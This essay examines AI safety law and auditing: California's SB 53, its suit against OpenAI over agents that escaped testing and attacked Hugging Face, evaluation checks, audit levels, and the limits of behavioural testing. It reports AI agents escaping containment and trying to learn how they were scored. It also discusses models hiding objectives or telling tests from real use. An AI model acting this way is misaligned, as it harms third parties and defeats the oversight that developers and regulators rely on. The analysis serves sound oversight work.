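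The companies may also be wrong to suppose that their voluntary policies are separate from the framework the law requires. The California Legislature defined a framework by function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework both seem to fit that description, whatever the companies call them. The Attorney General could argue that developers must comply with these policies too, although a developer would answer that the Act requires only one framework and that the developer chose which one. The ban on false statements is harder to avoid because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore be penalized for falsely claiming to follow a voluntary policy, even if it could not be penalized for abandoning that policy.

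### California's suit against OpenAI

No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on any of these five disputes. California has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, but over a separate incident. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that the state served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September while continuing to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law.

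California sued on November 16. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute as legal bases, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim, because that law covers unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones.

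The choice makes sense because California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works, and the enforcement section of SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. The state is also seeking smaller penalties, but potentially many more of them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 against each defendant for each violation proved. At that rate, 400 violations by one defendant would total $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

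California's complaint concerns the difference between what OpenAI said it did and what it actually did. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to comply with its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. Because those assurances described an ongoing practice, the state will need evidence of what OpenAI was doing throughout the period, not just on the day of the attack.

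An OpenAI spokesman said California was singling out the company for a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

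A developer could report every incident SB 53 requires and still leave out most of the occasions on which it lost control of a model. According to the state, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of these episodes may not have been critical safety incidents under the Act. Three of the Act's four definitions of such an incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, and only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's computers without deceiving OpenAI, the incident might fit none of these definitions. The Assembly's summary confirms that late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

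The Attorney General learned of the 80 cases by investigating, and considers even OpenAI's answers to the investigation inadequate. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### Scoring the frameworks themselves

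A developer can follow its safety framework and still have committed to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores what 12 companies had promised in their frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%, and many elements of the frameworks were missing or too vague.

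These scores measure plans rather than conduct, and they predate the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. The criteria also come from older industries, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is. But the scores help in interpreting any count of broken promises. Suppose one developer makes 40 promises that outsiders can check and keeps 34 of them, while another makes five and keeps them all. The second has a perfect record, but the first has kept nearly seven times as many promises. A recipient who published only the number of broken promises would penalise the first developer for being specific, so each count should appear next to the number of promises that outsiders could check.

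Legislators could instead require every framework to contain certain promises. Gallagher favours this, and compares the present system to letting a public company write the accounting rules for its own audit. She also reports the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball that SB 53's lack of prescriptions is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. His argument is persuasive for technical tests, which can be out of date within months, but much less so for requirements about records. A legislature could require developers to date every assessment, name the snapshot tested and publish a change to the framework before releasing a model under it, and those rules would not become obsolete as models improved.

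## Checking reported safety evaluations

If a developer does date its assessments and name its snapshots, its model report might contain an entry like this invented one: "On 14 May we gave the final snapshot 40 hacking tasks. It solved two, so it is below our threshold for serious cyber risk." A recipient who accepts this entry accepts five separate claims, and no single check covers all five.

| Claim | How it could be wrong | Best available check |
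|---|---|---|
| The developer ran this test and got this score | Nobody ran it, or someone miscounted | Rerun the test; read the logs |
| It tested the model it is selling | The score belongs to an earlier snapshot | An attested test run |
| The testers tried hard enough | They allowed one attempt per task and no tools | External evaluation before release |
| The entry includes all relevant results | Another test went badly and the developer left it out | A test plan filed in advance; protected disclosures by employees |
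| The conclusion follows | The tasks have little in common with real attacks | Expert review with access to staff |

Rerunning the test is the most direct check on the score, though chance affects the result. If the model has a 5% chance of solving each task, it will solve two of 40 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. An outsider who sees it solve four in a rerun has no reason to suspect fraud. A rerun also repeats any faults in the original test.

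The number of attempts matters because a model that usually fails at a task may succeed if it can keep trying. If it solves a task in 2% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Hackers can often keep trying, so a score from single attempts would understate the danger. An outside evaluator should therefore decide how many attempts to allow instead of copying the developer's choice.

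A developer could also repeat the whole test and publish only the most reassuring run. If each run has a one-in-four chance of falling below the threshold by luck, five runs give the developer a 76% chance of having at least one "pass" to report. This is outcome switching, as in medical research, and the remedy is much the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends registering the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone knows the results. If the plan promised one run with ten attempts per task, a recipient can ask for the results of that run. Without a plan, the recipient may learn about the other four runs only from an employee who remembers them and has legal protection against dismissal.

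A reviewer has to know where the threshold came from to judge whether the conclusion follows. If staff set it in January, they can't have fitted it to May's result. The reviewer is most likely to find out from interviews and internal messages.

### Proving which model took the test

Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has many snapshots and variants of its models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product. A single snapshot can also behave differently after the company changes its filters, its tools or the standing instructions it gives the model. A favourable result for the version tested may therefore not hold for the one customers use.

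An attested evaluation addresses part of this problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test in a trusted execution environment, the protected chip mode that can also sign records of training. In outline, it would work like this:

1. The developer loads the model and the evaluator loads the test. The chip signs a hash of each, along with the score.
2. When the developer puts a model on sale, the chips that run it sign a hash of what they are running.
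3. The evaluator compares the two hashes of the model.

The environment can also hide the model's parameters from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer, so the developer can't train its next model on those questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this kind of evaluation on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use.

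Matching hashes of the model don't verify the filters around it, so the signed record has to cover the filters too. A genuine record also doesn't show that the test was any good. A developer could run 20 attested tests and hand over only one. Numbering every run would reveal that runs were missing, but only if they took place on chips in the scheme. The doubts about the chips' security apply here too.

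A simpler method needs no special hardware. The auditor records statistical patterns in the tested model's answers, then looks for the same patterns in the public version's answers. This can reveal a substitution, but it can't prove that the two models are identical.

### How much time and access outside testers get

External evaluators can't test a model thoroughly if the developer gives them only a few days with a heavily filtered version. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they can show that a model is as safe as an earlier one, or can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get adequate time and access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission.

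The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what developers allowed for models released in 2025.

| Developer and model | Named outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine | Version without safety training or filters | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Ordinary version with filters off | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks |
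| xAI, Grok 4 | None | Version without safety training or filters | Over 5 weeks |

Much of this information is self-reported, since it comes from the companies' answers to a survey. xAI's five weeks of testing seem generous, but the company didn't name its testers, so nobody can ask them whether that was enough time or what they found. OpenAI named its testers, and some could publish their own accounts after the company's review. But OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system card, and the outside tests finished only after it had put the model into broad internal use. At Google DeepMind, outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models it examined from Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

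### What outside reviewers have been able to confirm

Few developers' scores can be compared with independent ones, so it is hard to tell how far the two usually differ. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often leave out the methods of outside tests and sometimes the testers' names, and contracts restrict what evaluators may publish. A difference between two published scores may therefore reflect different tools or numbers of attempts rather than a misleading report.

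British and American government testers have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is good for users, but the model report describes the repaired model, so the public can't use it to judge how reliable the developer's own testing was.

Sometimes reviewers can't reach a conclusion. METR said that OpenAI had given it less time with o3, a 2025 model, than with earlier models, and too little access to data and to the model's internal reasoning. The news story *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* quotes METR as saying that these limits "prevent us from making robust capability assessments". OpenAI later said it was looking for ways to share more. A reader who saw only that METR had tested o3 could have taken the testing as an endorsement.

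Reviewing a developer's reasoning is a different job from testing its model. When Anthropic asked METR to review its pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage its work, METR examined the company's methods, test results, and descriptions of how it used and safeguarded the models. In one such review, METR also read an unredacted document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of the public version can't check for themselves. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI privately told METR what it expected from its future models, and METR used this in its risk analysis.

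METR also investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. It reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored. So an outsider could establish the scale of a known incident and form a view of the agents' aim. But examining one incident doesn't reveal how many others there were. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from California's investigation, which had subpoena power.

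### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want to replace these occasional, negotiated reviews with regular audits. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need "deep, secure access to non-public information". They would examine the whole company, including its internal models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a company whose public chatbot behaves well may still guard a research model badly.

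An audit would state one of four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to trust it.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What it can still miss | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model, its reasoning, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Model with safeguards removed, sample logs, compute records, staff across several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
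| 3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Parameters of all models, continuous monitoring, any relevant record or employee | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

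The levels correspond fairly well to the five claims about the hacking test. An auditor at the limited level can run its own tests but accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At the moderate level, it also repeats a sample of the developer's tests and checks that the tested model is the one on sale, which should expose selective reporting in the areas it examines. An auditor at the moderate level still can't rule out that the company ran a test on a secret model, because that requires an accounting of chips and computation, which only the two highest levels include.

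Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level for all frontier AI and the moderate level soon for the most advanced developers. Their timetable for the moderate level looks optimistic, since METR's brief review of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on what Anthropic told it and was much closer to a limited audit. The dates for the two highest levels also assumed large investments starting soon after January 2026.

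An audit's conclusion would expire when its assumptions stopped holding. If an auditor approves a model with a certain filter and the company later loosens the filter, the approval should lapse or go back for review. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. A developer that withheld its May test logs, for example, would no longer get the benefit of the doubt.

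Many of the paper's authors work at organisations that test AI models or would like to audit them, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits. They are candid about the weaknesses, though, and warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise. They also estimate that organisations dedicated to this kind of safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people in total.

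### Can a test show that a danger is absent?

An auditor who confirmed everything about the test of 14 May would still know only what the model did that day. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this is too little for some of the assurances that governments now expect. Their argument has four premises:

1. New laws and codes call for evidence that models lack certain dangerous properties, such as a hidden objective, meaning a goal the model pursues without revealing it.
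2. Ordinary safety tests record only what a model does in situations that testers set up.
3. A model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it.
4. Independent testers rarely have the access to look inside the model instead, and the methods for doing so are immature.

They conclude that assurances about such properties are "fragile", meaning that either no independent party can reproduce the check or the evidence does not support the inference. A fragile assurance may still be true.

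The premise about what the law requires is the easiest to dispute. SB 53, for instance, does not require anyone to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu concede that a company can satisfy a law's wording without meeting their standard, and they checked the original legal text for only four of the 21 laws, codes and proposals in their survey. Their point is stronger as a warning to readers, who may take a published finding of "low risk" as proof that someone ruled out the danger.

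Tests record only behaviour, which is enough to support many claims. One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits. If a model gives no harmful answer to 300 randomly chosen requests, a reader can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful answers is below 1% for requests of that kind. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough for claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability. The inference from a sample holds only if the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere, and that assumption fails for a model with something to hide.

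The better a model can hide an objective, the less a passed test should reassure a reviewer. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one would always pass. If a model with a hidden objective would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers her estimate to about 0.6%. If it would pass 90% of the time, her estimate falls only to 9%. She can't tell from the test result alone which case she is in. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models could distinguish a test from real use, which gives some reason to worry about the second case.

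Examining a model's internal workings can help check a reported safety evaluation. In one experiment, teams competed to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with tools for examining the model's internals did substantially better than a team denied access to its data. In another experiment, researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

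Even with those figures, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. In a batch of 100,000 answers, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would flag 95 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so about 91% of its alarms would be false. The probe would help investigators decide what to examine, but it couldn't settle whether a model is honest.

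Seth and Sankarapu consider five objections:

- **Good tests and structured safety arguments are enough, as they are in aviation.** They reply that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, and that nobody yet understands the ways AI can fail nearly as well.
- **Methods for looking inside models are too immature.** They agree that the methods can't carry a legal requirement yet, and propose only a voluntary trial.
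- **Internal evidence could be just as fragile.** They call this the strongest objection to their proposal, and answer that several independent kinds of evidence would be harder to fool than one.
- **The real problem is access.** They reply that evaluators with more access still mostly test behaviour.
- **Developers can contain a model whether or not it is trustworthy.** They accept that containment limits the damage, but it answers a different question from whether the model has a hidden objective.

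The objection about containment deserves more weight than it gets. Regulators usually care about harm, so they need less certainty about a model's aims if they can check that it has no route to the outside. But several models escaped in 2026, so developers can't take containment for granted either.

In the proposed trial, a developer would make a narrow claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would support the claim with a linear probe, an experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to produce the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. Outsiders would set the minimum standards in advance, try to reproduce the results in a trusted execution environment, and publish the outcome even if they failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler steps could work now on models with 7–70 billion parameters, but not yet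 on the largest ones. They would substantially revise their view if ordinary tests began routinely catching hidden objectives before release, or if trials showed that internal evidence added nothing.

### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has fewer than 200 staff. The Next Web reported that developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards, so that it can test for abilities such as automating cyberattacks. Developers can leave their agreements with the center at any time, and the center can't demand documents or block a release. Recruitment is also difficult. The White House removed one director after four days, reportedly because the director had come from Anthropic.

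In June 2026 an executive order called for government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but kept that access voluntary. But Lawfare, a legal publication, reported that the Commerce Department used export controls that month to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government can therefore take a model off the market through trade law, but the centre that tests models has no such power.

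Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million, and Brundage and colleagues note that it publishes more about its methods and findings than other governments do. Seth and Sankarapu interpret the removal of "safety" from the names of the British and American bodies as a retreat. The American agreements have grown from two companies to five, which is evidence against that, though a government can test more models and still ask narrower questions about them.

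### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends California's general approach. It argues that legislators who act before they have evidence about AI risks may entrench bad rules, but if they wait, the harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the basis for them, because they have most of the expertise, and it empowers government to verify what they report.

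This is a good argument for starting with self-reports, since a legislature that wrote detailed tests in 2025 would probably be rewriting them now. But it depends on someone verifying the reports. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, and the state learned most about OpenAI's lapses by investigating after an attack. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a first step, and accept that California has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

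### California's auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", which will need proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but a court that hears a claim for harm may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That gives developers some reason to buy an audit, and to prefer an auditor whose report would look good in court.

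CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the companion law, which requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state AI laws. Anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who blow the whistle. The analyst Justine Gluck told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Under the original deadlines, much of California's system would arrive after 2027, but Newsom has ordered the agencies to speed up.

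In November Newsom published recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory through training, development and release. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed organisations would turn state standards into test procedures, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would help with the claim that a model report shows all relevant results, because the regulator would receive an account that the developer had not edited. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals:

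- Protection for whistleblowers would extend to contractors and former employees, which would cover a contractor who ran a test that later disappeared from the report.
- Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- They would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- A surcharge on the fees they pay auditors would fund a public computing service.

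The surcharge is an odd choice because it makes auditing slightly more expensive. It would do little harm if the state set how much auditing a developer needs, but a developer who could choose the amount would have a reason to buy less.

None of this is binding yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed before he left office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. Legislators return on 7 December. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January.

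### The federal bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would require outside reviews of AI developers, including a yearly audit of whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The audit would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would have to describe every material deviation and the reason for it, and the lead auditor would have to sign the report. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days. The auditor's job would be to compare plans with outcomes, a role that most medical journals still lack.

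The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework was good enough. The organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften the findings first. It would have a right to see unredacted records and to have access to systems and staff, and would have to disclose any material limit on its access.

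An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make. This gives auditors a good reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness so that whatever goes wrong will be somewhere in the report. The government would therefore have to penalise auditors for padding their reports as well as for leaving problems out.

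The cost would be small for companies of this size, though finding enough qualified assessors looks harder than paying them. If each six-monthly assessment cost the same as a moderate-level audit, about $1 million, a developer would pay $2 million a year, or 0.06% of the minimum AI spending that puts it in this group.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The federal bill would have developers choose and pay their own auditors, but it forbids fees that depend on the result of a compliance audit. SB 813 has a similar rule for verification organisations. These rules stop the crudest form of bribery, but auditors still have a financial reason to please developers who might rehire them. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects four more annual audits. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the auditor loses $1.2 million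 in expected fees, more than it earned from the audit.

A common remedy in other professions is to limit how much of a firm's income comes from one client, often to 10% or 15%. An auditor that worked only for five AI developers of equal size would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of work. They list insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by the regulator as possible sources of payment, but think there is too little evidence to recommend one. The Gujarat experiment, in which auditors were randomly assigned and centrally paid, provides some of the best evidence available.

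California's recommendations come closest to that arrangement, since under them the state would consider assigning auditors itself. Changing who pays would not be enough on its own, because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs that developer's permission to see the next model. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. A legal right of access, like the one in the federal bill, would remove that pressure.

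Even auditors who are assigned to a company and guaranteed access could still hope for a job there. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version forbids them to seek or accept a job there while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could accept an offer the week after signing the audit report. Experts move easily between auditing and working for AI companies. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. However, a long ban might drive scarce specialists out of auditing.
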